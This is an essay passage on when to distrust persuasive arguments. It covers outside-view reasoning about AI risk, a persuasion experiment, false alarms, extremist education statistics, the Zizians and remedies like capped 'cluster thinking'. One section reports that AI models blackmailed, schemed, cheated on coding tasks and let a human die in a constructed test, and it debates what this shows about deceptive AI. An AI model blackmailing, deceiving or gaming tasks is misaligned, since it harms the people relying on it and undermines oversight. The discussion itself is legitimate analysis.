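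MIRI also objected that the outside view works against every unusual claim, including the true ones. Suppose Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder, had predicted that he would save a billion lives. Hardly anyone in history could credibly have said the same, so a listener using the outside view would have dismissed him along with everyone else who made such a claim. MIRI thought that missing every "first" was acceptable where experiments are easy to run, but not where a mistake could be fatal.

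This assumes a listener who can tell good reasons from bad. MIRI agreed with Alexander that a useful argument must work better for true conclusions than for false ones, but whether it does depends on the listener as well as the argument. An agronomist could have examined Borlaug's wheat, but someone who knew nothing about farming and had met many people with plans to save the world would have been right to doubt him. Cegłowski had said he was like the second listener, so telling him to study the arguments did not solve his problem.

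The LessWrong critic who brought up Los Alamos accepted this consequence, writing that people who can't evaluate the arguments probably shouldn't have an opinion either way. The critic also noticed that suspending judgment doesn't settle what to do, since not knowing where the bullet is in Russian roulette is no reason to pull the trigger.

MIRI also argued that the surface cues were good, and named ten researchers who took the problem seriously, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. This is the part of its reply that a listener like Cegłowski could use.

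Most people will want to give both views some weight, but there is no agreed way to do it. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forecaster gives a 42% probability of doom on the inside view and 17% after taking everything into account, which amounts to dividing the odds by about three and a half. The forecaster's earlier method cut the risk by more than a factor of ten, and would have turned the same 42% into about 4% or less. Most of the rise in the final figure came from dropping that method, not from new evidence about AI. The decimal places in the title are therefore a poor guide to how certain the estimate is.

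### Who is entitled to stop listening?

AI developers can use the same defence against their critics. In a LessWrong thread about whether MIRI should seek out people who disagree with it, one commenter complained that epistemic learned helplessness had spread far beyond the fields where it makes sense. The commenter argued that AI safety researchers cannot follow a thought far enough to do good work if they keep stopping to wonder whether some smart person disagrees. The commenter added that talking to opponents has drawbacks and that past attempts had mostly failed.

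Another commenter replied with a hypothetical about two executives at a company about to build human-level AI. One says that MIRI seems wrong for many reasons but that they should talk to its researchers anyway. The other says that this would be learned helplessness, the cost is prohibitive, and it is time to turn the machine on. The commenter asked the first commenter which executive they agreed with.

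Alexander's reasons for ignoring arguments don't apply to the second executive. Alexander was an amateur in ancient history, and his opinion of Velikovsky affected nobody else. An executive who employs AI researchers can have them check MIRI's arguments, and other people will suffer if the executive is wrong. The researcher has a better case for shutting out critics for a while, because someone developing a theory can put off objections until there is something to test, though they have to be answered before a dangerous machine is running.

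### Alexander's persuasion experiment

If the idea of superintelligence really overpowers smart people's judgment, reading about it should change minds dramatically. Alexander ran an experiment on his Slate Star Codex readers in 2016 and reported it in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. About 3,000 people each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays, including a draft of Alexander's own, argued that AI was dangerous. The placebo was an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll arguing that we may not be living in a simulation.

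Readers rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10, and their average rose by half a point. Together, the four AI essays raised concern by a statistically significant amount more than the placebo did, but their effects did not differ significantly from one another. Among readers who had known only a little about the subject, the average rose by 0.8 points. After a month, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

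These numbers are hard to generalize for several reasons. The participants had chosen to read Alexander's blog, and 60% already knew the debate fairly well. Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, only 2,347 took the second. One commenter suspected that some readers had raised their ratings out of politeness, since they could tell which answer an essay on AI risk was meant to produce. Alexander had surveyed only half the sample beforehand, so that the rest would have no earlier answer to raise, and both halves ended up with similar ratings. But as the commenter replied, polite readers can inflate a rating even if they haven't given one before.

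Half a point is a modest effect for an idea with such a reputation, though most of these readers had already encountered it, and an average can hide a few large changes of mind. The experiment also measured only how far readers were persuaded, which doesn't show whether the arguments are sound. None of them read a good essay arguing against concern about AI risk. If Cegłowski's talk had lowered concern by the same half point, that would mean readers were agreeing with whichever writer they happened to get.

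### False alarms and ignored warnings

A popular outside-view argument is that people have feared new things before and nothing happened. Alexander responded to this argument in a 2024 essay on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, after seeing someone compare fears about AI to old fears about coffee. He wrote that one false alarm proves very little because people have also wrongly ignored warnings, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol. A critic who cites past false alarms as evidence against AI risk would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings. Alexander admitted that nobody seems to have done this for either side, and that insisting on it would rule out most of what people say in arguments.

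Alexander also caught his own side arguing from a single example. Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had enjoyed the story as a warning against overconfidence before he noticed the problem. Whichever side uses an example, the audience needs to know how the speaker found it, because it is slight evidence if it turned up in an unbiased survey and almost none if an advocate went looking for it.

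A count would also depend on how strictly the predictions are scored. The blogger algon33, in *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), argues that many famous false alarms were partly correct. Coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution, machines put textile workers out of work, and books weakened the habit of memorizing poems. The critics were wrong about the scale of the harm and missed the benefits, which algon33 thinks were larger. The warning about coffee houses would therefore count as a success if it were scored on whether they produced rebels, but not on whether they destroyed society.

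In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor describes how, since the First World War, the public has feared in turn that bombing, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming would end civilization. On his account, intellectuals first show that a disaster is possible in principle, then popularizers claim that it is coming soon, and after twenty or thirty years people lose interest. He thinks the case for AI doom makes the same jump from possible to imminent, but he still recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits.

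Some of his examples were real dangers, however. Smog and acid rain declined because governments required industry to clean up, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A warning that people heed will look like a failed prophecy afterwards. Nuclear war and climate change are still possible causes of disaster, and public boredom with them is not evidence that the risk is low. The record also cannot include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to record that it came true.

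In "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024), Alexander argues that someone who repeatedly warns that something might happen now has not made a failed prediction each time it doesn't. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine, and the same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

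Commenters on Astral Codex Ten asked when the doctor should give up. One answered with the example of an event that someone thinks will probably happen and that, if it does, is equally likely to fall on any of the next 1,000 days. The table applies Bayes' theorem to people who start with different degrees of confidence that the event will happen.

| Days without the event | Started at 99% | Started at 50% | Started at 10% |
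|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% | 33% | 5% |
| 900 | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| 990 | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

After 900 days without the event, the person who started at 99% has hardly changed their mind, while the person who started at 50% now thinks the event unlikely. Both have reasoned correctly. The first person should even be more worried about the next day than they were at the start, because the chance of the event happening that day has risen from 0.1% to 0.9%. Alexander is therefore right that a few safe doses don't discredit the doctor, but enough of them should.

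AI has no equivalent of the 1,000 days. As one commenter noted, it isn't clear whether to measure progress towards the danger in years, computing power or training data. Another commenter thought that warnings about human-level AI could never be proved wrong because they gave no date. Landau-Taylor makes the same complaint about careful forecasters, who describe only possible scenarios. A warning without a date may still be correct, but its author shouldn't get credit for never having been wrong.

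### Evidence from real models

Cegłowski's complaint about experiments is out of date. Researchers can now test whether AI models deceive people or resist control, and the dispute is now about what the results mean. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, lists several of these results. The essay reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by present methods will have alien goals and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone. The book's online appendix cites a Claude model that blackmailed and schemed, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and several models that chose to let a human die in a scenario constructed by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

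Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are human vices, so these results do not suggest alien goals. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI every day without catching it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour weak evidence, because companies train their models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. They conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than science, because it relies on long chains of reasoning about all-powerful beings and fits any observation after the fact.

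The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks, because we trust the colleague based on how much we know about people's behaviour when nobody is training them to seem nice. If a dangerous AI and a safe one would both behave well under today's conditions, then good behaviour is almost no evidence of safety (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). But if Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour for this reason, they cannot count every bad result in their favour without also saying how much bad behaviour a safe AI would show. A commenter on the review separately argued that an AI with ordinary human selfishness could also be disastrous if it became powerful enough.

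Barnett and colleagues have an obvious interest in the answer, since critics say their work will destroy the world, as they acknowledge in their opening. Still, they read the book and answered it, which the second executive was unwilling to do. Their theological comparison adds little to the objections to the evidence and reasoning that precede it.

### Truth or respectability?

The outside view of AI risk has changed a lot since 2009. Landau-Taylor dates the public's fear to the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022, and notes that the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created to publicize the danger of nuclear war, first cited AI as a threat in 2024. Someone who rejected AI risk because it sounded like science fiction would find that reason much less convincing today. But the central argument, that a machine smarter than people might pursue goals they don't share, has changed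 little.

A defence that relaxes only because an idea has become accepted would also have let in the case for compulsory sterilization, which most respectable people once accepted. Acceptance of a claim is good evidence only if the people who accepted it had checked it for themselves, which is hard for outsiders to tell. Landau-Taylor credits Yudkowsky's predictions with inspiring Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to create their AI laboratories. If he is right, their belief in powerful AI is not fully independent of Yudkowsky's, and counting all four as separate witnesses would exaggerate the evidence.

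The model experiments are a better reason to reconsider. They were done after Cegłowski's talk, and researchers who think Yudkowsky is wrong can repeat them. They show that models sometimes deceive and cheat, which makes the early steps of the argument more credible to someone who couldn't judge it in the abstract. They don't yet show that a more powerful model would escape control, so a listener could reasonably take the warning more seriously than in 2009 without accepting that everyone will die.

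## What happens when people drop these defences, and what could replace them?

### Educated terrorists

Goetz's theory predicts that people who learn to follow their beliefs to a conclusion will sometimes become dangerous. The main statistics that *Reason as memetic immune disorder* offers as evidence are about 75 Muslim terrorists. Goetz wrote that over half of them had gone to a Western college and only 9% to madrassas (Muslim religious schools). Goetz suspected that the terrorists had learned in the West to seek logical consistency and then applied that habit to the Koran.

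The figures are wrong. They come from *The Madrassa Myth* (2005), a New York Times op-ed by the journalist Peter Bergen and the researcher Swati Pandey. In the four attacks with the fullest records, 53% of the 75 terrorists had attended college, but this includes colleges anywhere in the world. Nine of the 75 (12%) had attended madrassas, and Goetz may have mistaken the nine for a percentage. A year later, *The Madrassa Scapegoat* (Bergen and Pandey, 2006) reported that 54% of 79 terrorists had some college education, but only 27% had studied in the West. The best educated group, the 12 men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, had mostly studied in the Middle East and North Africa.

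Even 27% is surely far above the share of all Muslims who have studied in the West. Recruitment could explain much of the gap. Bergen and Pandey looked only at major attacks on Western targets, which they thought required languages and technical skills that madrassas don't teach. A plot that needs pilots who can live unnoticed in America will include graduates even if education has no effect on what anyone believes. Bergen and Pandey also cite Marc Sageman, who argued that foreign students in the West may turn to militant Islam because they feel alienated or oppressed.

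Engineering was the most common field of study among these terrorists, followed by medicine. Alexander guessed that clever engineers had never been misled by an argument they lacked the skill to evaluate. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that about 45% of the Islamist militants whose university subject they could identify had studied engineering, several times the expected share. Gambetta and Hertog proposed two causes, blocked careers and personality. Engineering degrees promised high status in countries that then had few good jobs for engineers. They did not find the same excess of engineers in Saudi Arabia, which had plenty of such jobs. Engineers were also common in far-right groups but rare in left-wing ones, which suggests that the subject attracts people who like order and firm answers. Recruitment for technical skills does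 not easily explain this difference, because left-wing groups needed bomb-makers too.

A liking for firm answers sounds similar to Goetz's "logical closure", but it could produce the opposite behaviour. Someone who wants a question settled may stop thinking early, whereas Goetz's convert keeps reasoning from the belief until he reaches consequences that nobody else has noticed. None of these studies measured how far the terrorists reasoned from their beliefs, so the figures are poor evidence that skill in reasoning causes extremism, though they are good evidence that a degree doesn't protect people from it.

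### The Zizians

A more direct test would be a violent group whose members had learned from rationalists to take ideas seriously. The Zizians, a small group on the fringe of the rationalist community, may be one. They are named after Ziz, the pseudonym of Jack LaSota, whom the authorities describe as the leader. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who seem to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends are a cult.

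Authorities link the group to six deaths. In 2022 one member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and someone later killed the landlord. Rita and Richard Zajko, the parents of another member, died of gunshot wounds at their Pennsylvania home on New Year's Eve 2022. In January 2025 a border agent, David Maland, and another member died in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont.

Most of the resulting allegations are still unproven. In June 2026 a Pennsylvania prosecutor announced murder charges against the Zajkos' daughter Michelle, who denies any involvement. Teresa Youngblut, who was driving the car that Maland stopped, has pleaded not guilty to murder, and the US Department of Justice is seeking the death penalty. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported in September that the two sides in that case were still sharing evidence and that the judge had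 set another hearing for November 23. Prosecutors have also charged two people over the attack on the landlord, according to VTDigger.

LaSota faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive, and Maryland state charges of trespassing and illegally possessing guns and drugs. None of the charges against her that ABC News listed were for the killings. She will represent herself in the federal case, Fenton (2026) reported in November in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

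### Ideas or group pressure?

Some rationalists think the Zizians took ideas too seriously. Their usual example is the group's decision theory, which on this account told members always to escalate against threats, including threats from the law. The reasoning behind the rule is that if everyone can predict that a person will never give in, nobody gains by threatening that person, so the threats should stop. But this fails when the other side can't make the prediction. A police officer at a traffic stop knows nothing about the driver's decision theory, so the driver's resolve won't deter the officer, and acting on it could start a gunfight. Most people who accepted the argument in conversation would still pull over and show their licence. However, no trial has established that the theory had anything to do with the shooting in Vermont.

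Other rationalists doubt this explanation because the alleged actions don't follow even from the group's own premises. A person may reasonably fear that AI designers will care only about humans and leave animals to suffer, but it is hard to see how that fear could lead anyone to kill a landlord. Some of the doubters think that ideas explain why followers joined better than they explain what the leader believed.

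Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had already put more of the blame on groups in *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy* (2023). Habryka was trying to explain several disasters, including LaSota's circle, the troubled organization Leverage Research, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. FTX's founder was prominent in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people belong to religions with strange doctrines, and moderate religions mostly leave them sane, so Habryka looked for what makes a group act on its strange beliefs and suggested two processes that reinforce each other.

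Two processes can make a group more extreme. One is a race to signal virtue, in which members prove their commitment by going a little further than the last person. The other is evaporative cooling, in which moderates leave and make the remaining group more extreme on average, much as a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape. Suppose ten members range from 1 to 10 in extremity, with an average of 5.5. If the three mildest leave in disgust, the average rises to 7, although nobody has changed their mind. Members who want to seem committed then have to go further, which drives out more moderates. Habryka gave this account no more than a 50% chance of being the explanation.

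Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* also emphasizes how members treated one another. It describes research groups in which a trainer might break someone down in a six-hour session, then lie awake with panic attacks from her own session. Most people in the dysfunctional groups were already in a precarious position. Some were mentally ill or had survived abuse, and others could barely afford a place to sleep. But other research groups stayed basically normal to the end. If members of both kinds had read much the same essays, the essays can't be the whole explanation.

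The London bombers of 2005 look similar. Bergen and Pandey thought that local influences in Leeds, where three of the bombers spent time together at a mosque and a youth centre, mattered far more than their short visits to Pakistani madrassas. Still, group pressure alone doesn't determine what members will do to impress one another. That probably depends on the group's ideas, while the pressure determines how far members go. In a group that competes over meditation, for example, members will meditate to exhaustion.

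This affects which remedies will work. Better reasoning may help someone thinking alone, but an isolated group member who checks their conclusions with friends will hear that the conclusions are fine.

### Goetz's two warning signs

Suppose a friend argues that you should sabotage the car of a man who owns a factory farm. The friend says that his death will close the farm, that the closure will spare 100,000 animals, and that their suffering must outweigh one human life. You can't find the mistake in the argument. A good replacement for these defences should stop you from touching the car. It should also not have stopped the abolitionists, who were right even though they defied the common sense of their time.

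Goetz advised people to be very careful when they find themselves deviating from everyone around them, although Goetz thought that most people are already too careful about this. Goetz also advised them to listen to their feelings, because a repulsive conclusion may mean that they have reasoned away a defence against something dangerous. Rationalists still refer to this advice. Two posts from 2026, "Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism" and "Beware Even Small Amounts of Woo", link to Goetz's post.

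Both signs would be reasons to leave the car alone, and you can use them without finding the mistake. But if you live with your friend and six people who agree, you won't be deviating from anyone around you, so you would need to ask people outside the house. Your revulsion may also have faded if you have all discussed the plan for months.

Abolitionists would have done badly on the first test, because an opponent of slavery in a slave society disagreed with almost every respectable neighbour. The second test gives mixed results. Many white Americans found the idea of living as equals with black people repulsive, and by Goetz's rule they should have taken that feeling as a warning. But disgust at whippings and the sale of children also turned some people into abolitionists. Disgust at an act of cruelty seems much better evidence than disgust at a kind of person. A rule based only on disgust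 at cruelty would still forbid killing the farmer.

### Learning when to trust an argument

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, replied to Goetz in "Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy" (2010). She agreed that people's theories are often crazy and that most people stay out of trouble because they rarely act on them, but she did not want anyone to stop thinking. She compared explicit reasoning to a friend who is often wrong, and whom you can listen to safely only if you know his weaknesses.

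People can find the weaknesses by checking how often their own theories, their gut feelings, experts and local customs have been right about a particular kind of question, and then rely on whichever has done best. Salamon also advised people to plan for errors in their best guesses and to distrust beliefs that change quickly with whatever they have just read. In the farmer's case, you have no record of predicting what a business does when its owner dies. His heirs might sell the farm to a larger company that keeps more animals. If you believed none of this last week, that is another reason to wait.

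Salamon's method takes work, and some questions have no record to consult. Abolitionists fare better under it than under Goetz's method, but only those who had an example to cite. An American abolitionist in the 1840s could cite the British West Indies, where emancipation had not led to the massacres that slaveholders predicted, but one writing in the 1780s had no such example.

The 2017 post about buckets draws on another of Salamon's ideas. In her example, a child who wants to be a writer refuses to admit to misspelling "ocean" because the child has put "I misspelled a word" and "I can't be a writer" in the same mental bucket, so accepting one means accepting the other. The cure is to separate them. The post treats Goetz's disorder as the reverse problem, in which reasoning merges two buckets that had been safely apart. Your friend has merged "animal suffering matters" with "I should kill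 this man". The second follows from the first only if killing him would close the farm, killing is a permissible way to close it, and your friend is the right person to decide. Your friend can reject any of these assumptions and still care about animals.

The American founders also separated buckets when they believed in equality but didn't apply that belief to the people they owned. Separating two beliefs is honest only when one doesn't imply the other. Judging whether it does takes the same skill you lack if you can't find the mistake in your friend's argument, though the method does give you a list of places to look for it.

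### Limiting what one argument can do

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a remedy that doesn't require finding the mistake. "Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking" (2014) describes two ways of making a decision. Sequence thinkers break the question into steps, make their best guess at each one, and accept the conclusion that follows. Cluster thinkers look at the question from several perspectives, consider what each one implies, and limit the weight they give to very uncertain ones. Under cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another counts for no more than an argument that it is ten times better.

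The table applies this to the farmer, with invented scores. A positive score favours sabotage, and the cap is 10 in either direction.

| Perspective | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Your friend's calculation | +1,000 | +10 |
| Ordinary morality | −10 | −10 |
| The law | −10 | −10 |
| The record of political murders | −10 | −10 |
| Total | +970 | −20 |

A cap stops your friend from winning the argument just by claiming a larger number, because it makes no difference whether the plan would spare 100,000 animals or a billion. The drawback is that some enormous stakes are real, and the cap applies to those too, as it would to a correct warning about AI. Karnofsky still thought sequence thinking was useful for exploring ideas, but he preferred cluster thinking for the final decision.

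A cluster thinker in Virginia in 1790 could have counted the law, custom, the economy and the usual reading of scripture in favour of slavery, and one moral argument against it. Because the method caps the weight of each perspective, the moral argument would have lost. But the four perspectives were not independent, since slaveholders had done much to shape all of them, and the list left out the perspective of enslaved people. The method therefore depends heavily on who chooses the perspectives, even with the cap.

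Some effective altruists use a related rule that abolitionists would pass more easily. When an argument is both speculative and fanatical, they take it as a sign that something has gone wrong. A speculative argument relies on a lot of theory beyond what anyone has observed, and a fanatical one would commit all available resources to a cause that will probably fail. Abolitionists made large demands, but people could see the suffering they wanted to end.

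### Lines that no argument may cross

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance never to do certain things, such as murder, however good the argument. You can then admit that your friend's case is brilliant, or even half believe it, and still leave the car alone. Like Goetz's antibodies, the rule blocks the action without changing the belief, but people choose the rule deliberately and know it is there.

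The arithmetic behind Alexander's caution also supports this rule. Suppose one in 1,000 arguments for killing someone for the greater good is sound, and that you are a fairly good judge who accepts 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the rest. If you acted on every argument you accepted, you would kill more than 100 people by mistake for each justified killing. The one-in-1,000 figure is a guess, but it would have to be far too low for acting on these arguments to be sensible. Following the rule does mean wrongly refusing to act in the rare case where the argument is sound.

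Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, such as William MacAskill, offer a less rigid version. On one such view, people shouldn't do something that is very wrong according to some plausible moral theories and neutral according to the others. This rule would have favoured the abolitionists. Someone in 1790 who was unsure whether slavery was wrong could have seen that owning people might be monstrous, while no plausible theory required it. Your friend claims that sparing the farmer is also monstrous, so the rule is less decisive there and a fixed line is safer.

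Most abolitionists never needed to cross a line against killing. They gave speeches, petitioned legislatures, and refused to buy slave-grown sugar. A line against breaking the law would have been a mistake, since it would have stopped people from sheltering fugitives. The line against killing would have stopped John Brown, whose men killed five proslavery settlers in Kansas in 1856. But it would also have forbidden enslaved people to kill to escape, which few would accept now, so the line needs an exception for self-defence. Your friend will then say that sabotaging the car defends the animals. Anyone who draws such a line has to settle the exceptions before anyone asks them to kill.
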